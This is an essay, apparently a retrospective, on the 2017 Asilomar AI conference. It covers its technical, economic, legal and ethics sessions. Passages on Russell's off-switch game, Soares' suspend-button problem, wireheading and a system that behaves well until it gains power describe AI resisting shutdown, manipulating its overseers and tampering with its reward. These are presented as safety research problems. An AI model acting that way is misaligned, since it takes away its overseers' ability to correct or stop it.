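His own proposal built on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot learns a person's objective from her behaviour. Applied to the off switch, it gives a robot that is unsure what the person wants a reason to leave the switch alone, because she will use it only if that leads to an outcome she prefers. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable the switch. Russell presented this as a theorem, and an example (not from the slides) shows why it holds. Suppose the robot thinks there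 is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

- If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets her decide, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, letting her decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is always at least E[*U*], the value of acting at once, and at least 0.

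The argument holds only if the person recognises a bad action in time, and it weakens as the robot learns. Once the robot is certain of *U*, it gains nothing by letting her decide, and even a small chance that she will make a mistake is a reason not to let her.

Russell applied the same idea to wireheading, in which a reinforcement learner takes control of whatever produces its reward. If the reward signal is only evidence of what people want, tampering with it destroys useful information. Slate Star Codex reports that the technical people at the conference thought this kind of uncertainty was feasible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. The blogger also worried that people may not have anything as tidy as a value function, and that a machine that assumed they did might predict their behaviour very well while missing their morality.

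Russell admitted that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and listed this under "reasons for working hard". He found more hope in the vast records of what people do and how others react to it, and in the commercial reasons companies have to get values right long before superintelligence. His slides illustrated the commercial incentive with a headline about a household robot that had cooked the family's cat for dinner.

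He wanted safety to become part of what AI means, just as a civil engineer who says "I design bridges" doesn't need to add that they stay up. Two months later, Stanford FSI's abstract for a talk of the same title, *Provably beneficial AI* (2017), acknowledged that some in mainstream AI still dismissed these concerns.

### LeCun on what was missing

Saturday morning's session asked whether human-level AI will happen, when and how, and what obstacles remained. Hassabis, Kurzweil and LeCun gave the talks.

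In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) argued that machines lacked common sense and that to acquire it they would have to learn how the world works by observing it. He gave the example of a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too large". A reader knows that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if the last word were "small". The reader knows this from experience of putting things into containers, not from grammar. LeCun defined common sense as the ability to fill in blanks, such as a hidden part of a picture, a missing word or the result of an action.

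He supported this by arguing that the more information a machine has to predict, the more it can learn from each trial and the larger it can usefully be. LeCun compared the three main types of learning to parts of a cake.

| Type of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per trial | Part of the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | An occasional reward | A few bits | Cherry |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits | Icing |
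| Unsupervised (predictive) | Any part of its input from any other part | Millions of bits, but unreliable | Sponge |

LeCun also quoted the deep learning researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had noted that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that people live for only about 10⁹ seconds. That means about 10⁵ synapses to adjust for every second of life, and only the senses supply that much information. The weakness of this argument is that it counts bits regardless of how useful they are. Most of the detail in a video of a street, for example, is no help in learning how streets work.

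A machine with a good model of the world could plan by simulating the results of several actions and choosing the action with the best predicted result. This was hard because the future is uncertain. If a ball may roll left or right, a program that minimises its average error will predict a position in between, where the ball won't go. In video, the result is a blur. LeCun's favoured approach was the generative adversarial network (GAN), Goodfellow's invention, in which one network produces a possible future and a second learns to tell it from real ones. His laboratory had used GANs to predict the next frames of a video, but he said they were "far from a complete solution".

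Bengio had said much the same the day before, so two of the best-known deep learning researchers at the meeting agreed that their own methods were not enough. LeCun and the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI disagreed about reinforcement learning. LeCun insisted that the cherry was not a jab at it, since his laboratory used it too and had won a competition with a program that played the shooting game *Doom*. But he also wrote that reinforcement learning without a model of the world works in games and doesn't really work outside them. Metz reported in 2018 that the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI saw the self-learning techniques behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a path to superintelligence. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in January 2016, LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist.

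For safety, LeCun proposed an objective with two parts. The first was a hardwired "safeguard" that nothing could change, which he compared to an instinct. The second was trainable, and would learn to estimate the values of the system's human trainers by telling their actions from the system's own. "For once, I'm agreeing with Stuart [Russell]," he wrote. Both thought machines should learn values from behaviour. But Russell's off-switch argument depends on the machine staying uncertain, and LeCun's design has no obvious place for that uncertainty. The hardwired part is also close to what Russell warned against, because someone would have to write it correctly in advance.

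LeCun, Bengio and Hassabis then joined a panel with Dragan, Schmidhuber, Guru Banavar of IBM, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute and Tom Gruber of Apple. According to Metz, Etzioni said at an Amazon conference in March 2018 that AI systems were too limited for anyone to spend much time worrying about superintelligence, and called the worry "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

### How the obstacles stand in 2026

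LeCun was right about the importance of filling in blanks, although text turned out to be a far easier place to start than video. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of unlabeled text. They easily handle sentences like the one about the trophy. They can often learn a new task from a single example, an ability on Bengio's list. Attention, one of several advances that Bengio mentioned, became the core of their design later in 2017. GANs, which LeCun had called "extremely promising", play little part in them.

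Researchers still disagree about how machines can learn about the physical world. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) wrote that self-supervised learning, the newer name for predictive learning, "works great", but that generating the missing part of an input works only for text and other data made up of separate symbols. He thought machines still couldn't learn new tasks as quickly as animals, or reason and plan as animals do. In 2026 he still argues that language models are useful for writing code and finding information but are not a path to human-level AI, because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions.

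Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, disagrees. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, a report on a 2026 discussion, he stood by his forecast that AI will reach the level of a Nobel laureate in 2026 or 2027. The two men disagree partly because they are looking at different things. Most of the obstacles of 2017 look much smaller to someone who judges by programming or mathematics than to someone who judges by robots or by how little experience a child needs to learn.

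Bengio's complaint about superficial clues is harder to settle. A model trained on much of the internet is seldom tested on anything very different from its training data, so a good score may not show how it got the answers.

### Bostrom on openness

On Saturday afternoon the subject moved from how to build human-level AI to what would follow. Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn gave the talks, which the timetable lists without titles.

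Bostrom (2017) argued in *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* that superintelligence will probably follow if human-level AI arrives. He quoted the Go champion Lee Sedol to show how quickly confidence can disappear. Lee had expected to win his match with AlphaGo by "a near landslide", but by the third game he felt powerless.

Bostrom thought a good outcome required solving both the control problem (how to make a very capable system do what its developers intend) and the governance problem (how society should manage the transition). His main claim was that openness connects the two. When developers share their research and code, the leader's advantage over its nearest rival shrinks. He suggested a lead of a couple of years with little openness, a few months with a lot, and none at all if everyone shared everything. A small lead makes it harder for one group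 to keep all the benefits of AI. But Bostrom named three conditions, any one of which could make it disastrous:

- safety requires significant extra work after the AI system is finished;
- a safe system at first performs much worse than an unsafe one;
- advanced technology lets any small, competent group destroy the world, which he called the "vulnerable world hypothesis".

To illustrate the first condition, suppose the safety work takes six months. A developer with a two-year lead can do it and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead has to choose between safety and winning. Under the second condition, a developer who accepts worse performance for the sake of safety may lose to one who doesn't. Christiano's project at the workshop was an attempt to remove this condition by making aligned systems nearly as efficient as unaligned ones. Under the third condition, complete openness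 would give everyone the dangerous technology at about the same time.

Bostrom recommended "openness for now", together with preparations for a later stage in which trusted leading groups would coordinate or pool their work. These groups would hold back science and algorithms until it was safe to share them, and would commit credibly to sharing the benefits and influence. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the paper behind the talk, he judged the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. His long-term verdict was more complicated, and could depend on whether the aim is to help people alive now or to count all future generations equally.

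The plan would require developers to recognise when to stop sharing, and everyone outside the trusted groups would have to rely on a promise from people who had just become much more powerful. Bostrom asked his audience to suppose that one of the three conditions holds, but the slides contain little evidence on how likely any of them is.

At least one laboratory head shared the concern about racing. Dafoe later quoted Hassabis as warning in January 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. Hassabis expected such a race to be especially hard to prevent between national governments. Dafoe doesn't give the occasion, so Hassabis may or may not have said this at Asilomar.

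The superintelligence panel came between the three talks and the panel on technical research. Tegmark asked Selman, Chalmers, Musk, Tallinn, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Russell, Harris and Hassabis what they thought would probably happen if people succeeded in building human-level AGI, and what they would like to happen. *Superintelligence* (2017), a page on Harris's website, lists the same nine panellists. According to Metz, Musk said that humanity was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation. When someone asked how society could best live alongside superintelligence, he proposed a direct connection between brains and machines. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company that aimed to build one.

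### The technical research agenda

Saturday's last panel, on what researchers could do now, consisted of Amodei, Soares, Legg, Mallah, Ermon and Krakovna. Their writing and remarks elsewhere give a good idea of their priorities, though they may have stressed other things on stage.

Amodei prioritized problems that researchers could study in existing systems, as in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a discussion that July, reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve today's problems, and that people can do it in the same way as any other machine learning research. This partly avoided an argument about priorities, because researchers who wanted to focus only on short-term issues could still work on these problems. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, describes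 watching four White House symposia on AI at which researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only such issues.

Soares shared MIRI's focus on theory. In a 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI also published, he discussed the problem of giving a suspend button to a machine whose task is to fill a cauldron. Suppose the machine earns one point for a full cauldron. If it earns nothing when suspended, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it also earns a point for being suspended, it has a reason to get someone to press the button whenever that is easier than filling the cauldron. Researchers can study this problem without an advanced AI system, and experiments with weak systems may never reveal it, because those systems cannot influence who presses the button.

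Machine learning researchers had been arguing with MIRI about this approach for years. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion that included Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, in which Steinhardt listed three disagreements with MIRI. He said AI researchers did not generally recognise reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He was also less convinced than MIRI that developers have to build safety in from the start, and thought that the more technical safety research is done, the later in the process they can add it.

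The third disagreement has the largest practical consequences. If MIRI was right, the field might spend years improving systems whose basic design nobody could make safe. Experiments alone couldn't easily settle the question in 2017, because both sides could accept every result from the weak systems of the time.

MIRI pursued both machine learning research and more theoretical work. Jessica Taylor, who attended the Asilomar conference, described in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* a MIRI project that started from the possibility that future AGI would have much in common with existing machine learning systems. She had also recently explained the reasons for MIRI's more theoretical work, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

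The other panellists are harder to assign to one tradition. Krakovna's talk and Mallah's survey of the field had both covered the two kinds of research, while Ermon's work was closer to ordinary machine learning. The timetable gives nothing about Legg beyond his name and employer. Bostrom's talk had also combined the two traditions. His list of technical research included adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network) and interpretability, which machine learning researchers already studied, and reflective agents and corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction), which were closer to MIRI's interests.

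Interpretability, or working out why a system does what it does, came up throughout the conference, according to Slate Star Codex. The blogger connected it with a worry about value learning, which is that people can watch a system behave as if it had learned their values but cannot look inside to check. A system with other aims might behave well only until it had enough power to stop. Several teams were working on the problem.

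LeCun was not on the technical panel but spoke during it, and MIRI points readers to an exchange with him 22 minutes into the video. He and Soares had at least one clear subject to argue about, because that morning LeCun had proposed a hardwired safeguard that training could not alter. The suspend button is an example of how hard it is to design a safeguard that a capable machine has no reason to get around.

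## The sessions on economics, law, policy and ethics

The Asilomar conference covered economics early and law last. FLI has apparently not published transcripts of either, but slides are available from Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Sachs and Scherer, so their arguments are much easier to follow than those of the panellists.

### Brynjolfsson's opening talk

Brynjolfsson (2017), in *AI and the Economy*, began with horses. The economist Wassily Leontief had predicted that human workers would go the same way, and Brynjolfsson listed five reasons why they might not:

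- People have predicted the end of work for centuries, yet there are more jobs than ever.
- Automation lowers prices, so people buy more, and companies need workers to produce it.
- Human wants are unlimited, so there is always something new to make.
- Some human skills remain essential. The United States had more bank tellers, sales clerks, receptionists and secretaries in 2009 than in 1999.
- Unlike horses, people can revolt and change the rules.

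The second reason depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose a machine halves the labour needed to make a chair, and the lower price raises sales by 50%. Employment still falls by a quarter, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Sales would have to double to keep everyone in work. The bank teller example is also weaker now, since the number of tellers has fallen as customers have moved to online banking.

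Slate Star Codex reports a more careful version of the horse comparison from an unnamed economist at the conference. The stirrup and the railway both made horses more useful and increased their number, even though trains replaced horses on long journeys. The car then reduced the number of horses. Past inventions may have been like the stirrup for human workers, but we can't infer from that whether AI will be like the car.

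Brynjolfsson argued that digital progress makes the economy bigger, but that no economic law guarantees that most people will benefit. Technology can favour skilled workers over unskilled ones, owners of capital over workers, or a few superstars over everyone else in their field. He and McAfee had named the result the "Great Decoupling", in which output and productivity keep growing while jobs and typical incomes fall behind.

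He also described what had changed since his talk on the same subject in Puerto Rico. Economists who worried about automation had gone from "lonely voices" to a "growing chorus". The Nobel laureate Angus Deaton now thought robots were a far greater threat than globalisation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had compared areas of the United States that were more and less exposed to industrial robots. They estimated that each additional robot reduced employment by about seven workers, and that one new robot per thousand workers reduced wages by 1.2% to 1.6%.

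These were early figures. When Acemoglu and Restrepo published the paper in 2020, they put the fall in wages at 0.42%, about a third of the figure Brynjolfsson showed at Asilomar.

### McAfee and Sachs on jobs and pay

McAfee (2017) organised the talk *A FAQ on tech, jobs, and wages* as a series of questions. The first was what was happening in the labour market, and McAfee answered that it was "hollowing out". Middle-level jobs had been disappearing for about 40 years in the United States and other countries. McAfee blamed the automation of routine work such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, which is easy to hand over to a computer because it follows precise procedures.

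McAfee asked whether globalisation or China was mainly responsible, and answered "No". One chart showed that American manufacturing output kept growing between 1955 and 2015, while the number of workers fell from a peak of over 19 million in 1979 to about 12 million. He also quoted the economists David Autor and David Dorn, who had found that neither offshoring nor low-skilled immigration was central to the hollowing out. But *The China Syndrome* (2013), which Autor and Dorn wrote with Gordon Hanson, attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to imports from China. That is compatible with McAfee's answer that China was not mainly responsible, but a quarter is a large share to leave out.

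McAfee then attributed the absence of mass unemployment to economic growth, a flexible workforce and "downward mobility", meaning that people who lost middle-level jobs took worse ones. Unemployment was high only in particular groups. Slate Star Codex says most of the economists seemed convinced that technological unemployment was "happening already", but on McAfee's account much of the damage was to the quality of people's jobs. The economists were also a small sample, since only three guests had their main post in economics. The blogger suspected that the sample was biased and checked a survey of leading economists, who were uncertain but leaned the same way.

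The talk was weakest on consequences. McAfee showed charts of death rates and social decay in the United States and, two months after Donald Trump's election, spoke of the "politics of resentment". He warned, "If current trends continue, the people will rise up before the machines do." He admitted that the consequences were hard to state precisely, and showing these trends alongside automation does little to prove that automation caused them.

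Sachs's slides present three long-term trends of modern economic growth. Manual workers had fallen from around 70% of the labour force to about 10%. Working time had fallen steeply, to roughly 3 hours and 10 minutes per person over 15, presumably per day. Labour's share of income had fallen from about 50% to about 30%. The 30% figure is much lower than the usual estimates because Sachs counted "human capital", or education and skills, together with machines, so his "labour" seems to mean only what people would earn without their training.

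*Robots*, by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, explains how better robots could make people poorer. Robots increase output, but they also take jobs and attract investment that would otherwise go into machines that workers use. Wages then fall for anyone who competes with a robot. Young workers and future generations are more likely to lose when people save little, because there is less money to invest in either kind of machine. That morning, Brynjolfsson had quoted a similar paper by Sachs and others that warned of "long-term misery for all" unless governments redistributed from winners to losers.

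### What the economists wanted to do

All three economists expected the economy to grow but many people to lose out, and they disagreed mainly about the remedy. MIT IDE lists McAfee's proposals as education reform, less regulation and a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, a US benefit that tops up low-paid workers' incomes. His slides also mention a basic income, a higher minimum wage, more immigration and more infrastructure spending, but as ideas that various economists, technologists and politicians favoured.

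Sachs put less emphasis on work itself. MIT IDE's *Redefining Work, Income in the AI Economy* (2017) reports that in a seminar he gave on 24 March, eleven weeks after Asilomar, he recommended welcoming automation and focusing on how to distribute income rather than on creating jobs. He wanted some combination of taxes and transfers but was unsure which would be best.

The choice between these approaches depends on whether there will be enough jobs. The EITC goes only to people who earn something, so it helps if automation leaves people with badly paid work but does nothing for those with no work. A basic income would reach both groups, but it would cost much more because it also goes to people who don't need it. In his slides, McAfee described the underlying disagreement as one between optimists, who think capitalism has always created new jobs and that others underestimate it, and pessimists,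 who think others underestimate the technology. The AI researchers who told McAfee after his talk that he was underestimating the speed of change were evidently closer to the pessimists.

Brynjolfsson listed almost every option, from universal basic income and wealth taxes to competition policy and shared ownership of robots. He called them "design parameters", leaving open how far and in which direction to adjust each one. According to MIT IDE's *Erik Brynjolfsson* (2017), he described himself as a "mindful optimist" and wrote soon afterwards that the challenge was a world with "rapidly changing work", not one without work. His view differed from that of Sachs, who saw the long decline in working time as a basic trend of economic growth.

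Slate Star Codex describes top economists on at least one panel as very enthusiastic about retraining unemployed truck drivers to write software. The blogger wanted to ask how this would work when 30–50% of children fail high-school algebra, but the panel had moved on by the time he found the statistic. He conceded that one programme had turned Kentucky coal miners into web developers.

### The economics panels and the fireside chat

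The economics session opened with a talk by Daniela Rus, an MIT roboticist. Conn links to a recording of the talk but no slides. Rus then joined Ng, Suleyman, Vardi and Norvig to discuss "How AI is automating and augmenting work". Automating and augmenting work have very different effects on workers. A program automates a radiologist's job if it replaces the radiologist, and augments it if it points out suspicious areas on a scan. The same program can do both if it lets one radiologist do the work of two.

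These five panellists built the technology, and none was an economist, though Vardi was organising the summit on job automation. The second panel, on what AI would mean for the economy and society, had two economists, McAfee and Sachs, and two executives, Schmidt and Hoffman.

Kahneman's fireside chat was about what makes people happy. No written record of what he said is available, but Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman* (2018) quotes an interview in which he discussed the subject. He thought it "not at all obvious" that people were happier than they used to be, because they get used to most of what they have. He suggested asking, before giving people more goods, whether they will go on enjoying them. If he said the same at Asilomar, he raised a problem for everyone who had spoken before him that afternoon. Taxes and transfers can replace lost income, but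 if people soon get used to money, more of it may do little to replace a lost sense of purpose.

### The forecasts and later evidence

The economists' central forecast, that AI would enrich the economy while many workers lost out, is still hard to judge. There has been no mass unemployment, and in 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the American labour market since the release of ChatGPT. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen from the same year, reported a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where AI automated work rather than augmented it, the distinction in the title of Rus's panel. Both findings can be true, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the labour market. The enthusiasm for retraining people as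 programmers looks less justified now, as young software developers were among those most affected. McAfee's account of routine work doesn't fit language models well either, since they can do many tasks that never followed precise procedures. At a recent Hoover Institution event in which Brynjolfsson took part, panellists said that the limited data on AI at work were contradictory, and that existing retraining systems were too slow and fragmented for the changes many people expect.

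### Calo on the policy response

Calo's talk on Friday morning survives only as a recording. In *Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy*, an abstract for another conference that year, Calo (2017) argued that policymakers were paying attention to AI, as they had not during earlier scares about it. The Obama White House had held four workshops on AI in the summer of 2016, and both houses of Congress had held their first hearings on the subject. The European Commission had formed a committee on robotics and AI law, and Japan had opened a Robot Policy Office. These examples would have suited a session about progress since Puerto Rico, though Calo may have used others.

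Calo didn't expect the attention to lead to one big law. Stanford CIS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?* quotes him as saying there was "no possible way to have some omnibus AI law". He preferred to look at how technology changes people's lives and ask which assumptions behind existing laws no longer hold. The European Union has since adopted a general AI law, in 2024, which shows that passing one is possible but not that it works better than Calo's approach.

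### Scherer on regulation and liability

Matt Scherer, a lawyer in private practice, gave one of Sunday's two talks. *Public Risk Management for A.I* (Scherer, 2017) treated AI as a "public risk", meaning a danger from something mass-produced or widely distributed that the people at risk cannot control. Nuclear technology and cars are examples. In a later talk, Scherer explained that there were almost no such risks before the Industrial Revolution, and courts dealt with harm one dispute at a time. Industrial societies then developed the methods in this table.

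| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm occurs | Legislation, agency rules, subsidies | Industry standards |
| After harm occurs | Common law (rules that courts develop case by case) | Consumer choice |

Scherer saw problems with using any of these for AI. Legal systems assign rights and duties to persons, and machines aren't legal persons. Developers can work in secret, or in several countries at once. A danger that no maker planned may appear only when components from different makers interact. Even a regulator who finds a dangerous system may be unable to understand how it works.

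Markets are also weak because buyers know less about the risks than sellers do, and insurers struggle to price the risks of a new technology or to cover very large-scale harm. Scherer compared self-regulation to a fox guarding a henhouse. Under self-regulation, the industry decides how much risk the public should bear, and any company that dislikes the rules can leave, so the standards are usually either weak or unenforced.

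He nevertheless thought that industry standards might work for AI. Companies had begun before any disaster forced them to, and the field had welcomed lawyers and ethicists. His examples of good intentions included OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association that several large technology companies had founded in 2016. He also had an answer to the problem of enforcement, which was tort law, the part of the law that lets injured people sue. It would work in four steps:

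1. The industry reaches a real consensus and writes it down as a standard.
2. An AI system that doesn't meet the standard injures someone, who sues the maker.
3. The court has to decide whether the maker took reasonable care, and treats the standard as the measure of it.
4. Later courts follow the decision, so the standard binds even companies that never agreed to it.

American courts don't always defer to an industry in this way. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of the industry didn't provide them. This helps Scherer in one respect, because a weak standard wouldn't necessarily protect the companies that wrote it. A more serious difficulty is that tort law acts only after the harm. The prospect of a lawsuit deters a company that could pay the damages, but not one that might cause an accident too large for anyone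 to compensate. The victim must also prove what caused the injury, which is hard for the same reasons Scherer gave in arguing against regulators.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) had proposed a larger role for government, in which Congress would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, and victims would usually have to prove negligence. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to seek certification.

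Both versions rely on lawsuits to give the rules force, but a public agency writes the rules in the 2016 version, while the industry and its advisers write them in the 2017 version. Scherer told the audience at Asilomar that they had a rare opportunity to shape policy "without going to a government for approval". This was an attractive offer to the companies in the room, but it again raises the problem of an industry policing itself. It also relies on outsiders keeping their influence over the standards once these become expensive to follow.

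Two ethicists at the conference raised the further liability question of whether the law should judge a machine as it would a person. Asaro (2017), in *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, had pointed out at the workshop that whoever causes a harm may be neither legally nor morally responsible for it. In an interview after the conference (Conn 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, gave the example of a driver who swerves by reflex and hits another car. Nobody would call that premeditated, but if a self-driving car does the same thing, the injury starts to look deliberate, because someone programmed or trained the car beforehand.

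Scherer also asked for help with a draft called *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the engineering association IEEE had published for comment in December 2016. One of its planned standards would require autonomous systems to be transparent to users, regulators, accident investigators and courts. This aim was generally popular, but a company that discloses how its system works may lose its intellectual property, and the information may help someone who wants to cause harm.

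### Roff and autonomous weapons

Roff gave Sunday's other talk, for which Conn's page has no slides or recording. According to Krakovna, her subject at the workshop was meaningful human control of weapons. She and Richard Moyes had written a briefing paper on the same subject the year before for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. They argued that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, time for a person to make a judgement and intervene, and someone who can be held accountable.

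These conditions rule out some arrangements that look like human control. An operator who has three seconds to approve a target and sees only a coloured square on a screen is making the decision in name only. The definition also shows why a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would be difficult to write, since a government could add a person to the process without giving them any real control.

Lin credited Roff and Asaro with slow but real progress at the United Nations, where governments had agreed in December 2016 to hold formal meetings on such weapons. He was less hopeful about the United States. He told Conn that he would have been more optimistic about AI ethics in general a year earlier, but since the election he had doubted whether the rule of law would hold.

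### The three Sunday panels

The seven members of the panel on policy and governance were Rees, Roff, Matheny, Goose, Beridze, Kambhampati and Romero. Roff, Goose and Beridze had all worked on weapons issues. Goose wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons and may have disagreed with Matheny of IARPA on this, but the timetable doesn't show whether they discussed it.

Slate Star Codex reports in general terms that many of the lawyers and political scientists at the conference concentrated on autonomous weapons, while others were thinking about an AI arms race, in which close rivals would neglect safety, as Bostrom had also warned. The blogger explains in his own words that a government can regulate all the competitors within one country, but countries have to cooperate with each other because no such authority exists between them. This distinction explains why the same problem can lead one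 person to call for regulation and another for a treaty.

The law panel consisted of Crawford, Scherer, Calo, Google's general counsel Kent Walker, and Altman. Crawford and Calo had already argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a 2016 *Nature* article, that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. The conference was an obvious place to repeat the point because Saturday afternoon had been spent on superintelligence.

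Walker and Altman led or represented organisations that any new rules would affect, and Scherer had just warned about letting the industry set its own rules. All five could easily have agreed on standards in general and disagreed on who should enforce them. Altman's later position was closer to Scherer's article than to his talk. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable AI models, which goes further than a voluntary certificate.

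Two members of the ethics panel worked on projects that Scherer had recommended that morning. Kay Firth-Butterfield represented the IEEE, and Wallach had proposed "governance coordinating committees" to bring together government and private efforts to manage a technology's risks. The other panelists were Rossi, Boden and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. Rossi had argued at the workshop for building ethical laws into AI systems as constraints. Wallach proposed building institutions around the systems, which may suit questions where people have not yet agreed on what the law should be.

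### Law and ethics alongside the technical sessions

The timetable kept these subjects largely apart from the technical ones. None of the 17 people on Sunday's panels had been on a panel on Friday or Saturday, and only Calo had given a talk in the main programme before Sunday. No lawyer was on Saturday's programme, when the researchers discussed what to do about human-level AI. The lawyers spoke in the last session before lunch and departure, and there was no breakout session afterwards to discuss their arguments.

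The blogger at Slate Star Codex joked that the organisers had put an afternoon on superintelligence between respectable subjects, such as autonomous weapons and biased algorithms, so that sceptical researchers could say they had come for the rest. If he was right, law and ethics mattered to the conference partly because they would attract these researchers. But he was an outsider guessing at the organisers' motives, and the Puerto Rico conference had used the same order of subjects.

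Some technical speakers did raise social and political questions. Bostrom had connected safety research with governance. According to Lin, Kurzweil said on the superintelligence panel that even perfect AI would leave a "social and political problem" of how to prevent its abuse, and Harris made a similar point. Lin also thought Russell's work on aligning machines with human values left open what the right values were. These speakers all worked on AI or wrote about its future, and nobody from law or public policy was on stage to reply.

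Some of the problems needed both kinds of expertise. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that a program made the decision and nobody can find out why. This case involves both interpretability, which machine learning researchers study, and due process, the legal right to a fair procedure. Crawford had worked on this subject, according to her biography in the Future of Life Institute's booklet, but she was not on the technical panel where interpretability might have come up.

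Lin partly defended the division of labour. He told Conn that it is efficient for engineers to leave some questions to lawyers and ethicists, but that they cannot hand over all their responsibility, because they make ethical choices whenever they design something. He mentioned health apps that failed to track women's periods because the men who wrote them hadn't thought of it. Scherer also seems to have noticed some distance between the groups. His last slide told the AI researchers not to fear "law, policy, and ethics people" but to engage with them, and asked the lawyers and ethicists to engage with each other.

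## What participants and outsiders wrote about the meeting

Most participants who wrote about the conference were enthusiastic, especially about the other attendees. FLI had invited them, and some worked for institutes that shared its donors, so their accounts were likely to be favourable. Most of the critics had not attended, and they wrote more about who was there than about the talks.

### Accounts by participants

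The fullest account is by Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex under the name Scott Alexander. He published it in February 2017, a month after the conference. Siskind already thought that AI risk deserved serious attention, but he first tried to turn down the invitation because he had never programmed anything more complicated than "HELLO WORLD". The organisers told him they wanted people from many fields to discuss risks ranging from unemployment to drones to superintelligence.

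Siskind spent the first night star-struck. He was still wondering how to introduce himself to the philosopher David Chalmers when Chalmers came over and asked if he wrote the blog. Siskind also described discussions that strayed far from the programme. AlphaGo was winning with moves that human masters had dismissed centuries ago. A couple of people wanted to use it to judge whether centuries of competition had brought human players close to perfect play, or whether conformity had kept them from exploring whole areas of the game. Someone also brought up People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners. An expert replied that the problem was trivial, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. Siskind couldn't tell whether anyone in this discussion was serious.

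Patrick Lin, the ethicist, gave Conn an interview for FLI's website in April. He already knew many of the arguments, so his highlight was meeting people, and he hoped that his new contacts would lead to projects and funding. Conn replied that most of the participants she had spoken to also named the people as the highlight. Lin called the conference "a rare meeting of minds" and joked that Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, could do the most damage to AI safety by travelling back to Asilomar in January 2017. Two of his favourite speakers, Sachs and Romero, came from outside the usual AI conversation. He was also glad to see the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, because he thinks films strongly influence how people imagine AI.

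Others also thought that the disciplines needed to meet. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Council (2018), a speaker, apparently Wallach, recalls thinking that AI researchers "really did not know" the people outside their field who had studied the ethics of AI and robotics for years. He mentions machine ethicists, test pilots and experts on major accidents. He had applied for his FLI grant for this reason. The ethicists and lawyers, however, often knew one another already. Lin described Wallach and Calo as old friends who "run in the same circles". So the new contacts at Asilomar were probably between them and the AI researchers.

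The institutes wrote more formally. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, called the conference "an important moment in the development of AI" and praised the AI community's leadership. He also said that CSER's own researchers and advisers had helped develop the principles, so he was partly praising his colleagues' work. The Future of Humanity Institute published a short notice, mostly about talks by its own staff. The organisers were the most emotional, describing the meeting in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter as "extraordinarily inspiring" and recalling a "palpable sense of shared mission". Tegmark also told the story of FLI and its conferences in the epilogue of his book *Life 3.0*, published later that year.

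The accounts differ most in tone about the breakout groups. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes an orderly process in which the groups gave detailed feedback and came up with several new principles. Siskind thought most of the draft principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch geniuses debate them. His own table had an excellent moderator and reached what seemed in hindsight the obvious answer. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes at the project and others became very emotional about it. According to his girlfriend, some tables did everything short of coming to blows. This is second-hand and partly a joke, but it is consistent with FLI's report that some principles came back in several competing versions, as one would expect if people had argued hard over the wording.

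### How respectable AI risk had become

Siskind described the conference as partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. He thought it had created common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. The postdoc and professor who hid the same interest from each other could each have believed the subject was important but kept quiet for fear of what the other would think. Once both have watched a room of prestigious researchers applaud a call to break the taboo, neither has much reason to hide their interest.

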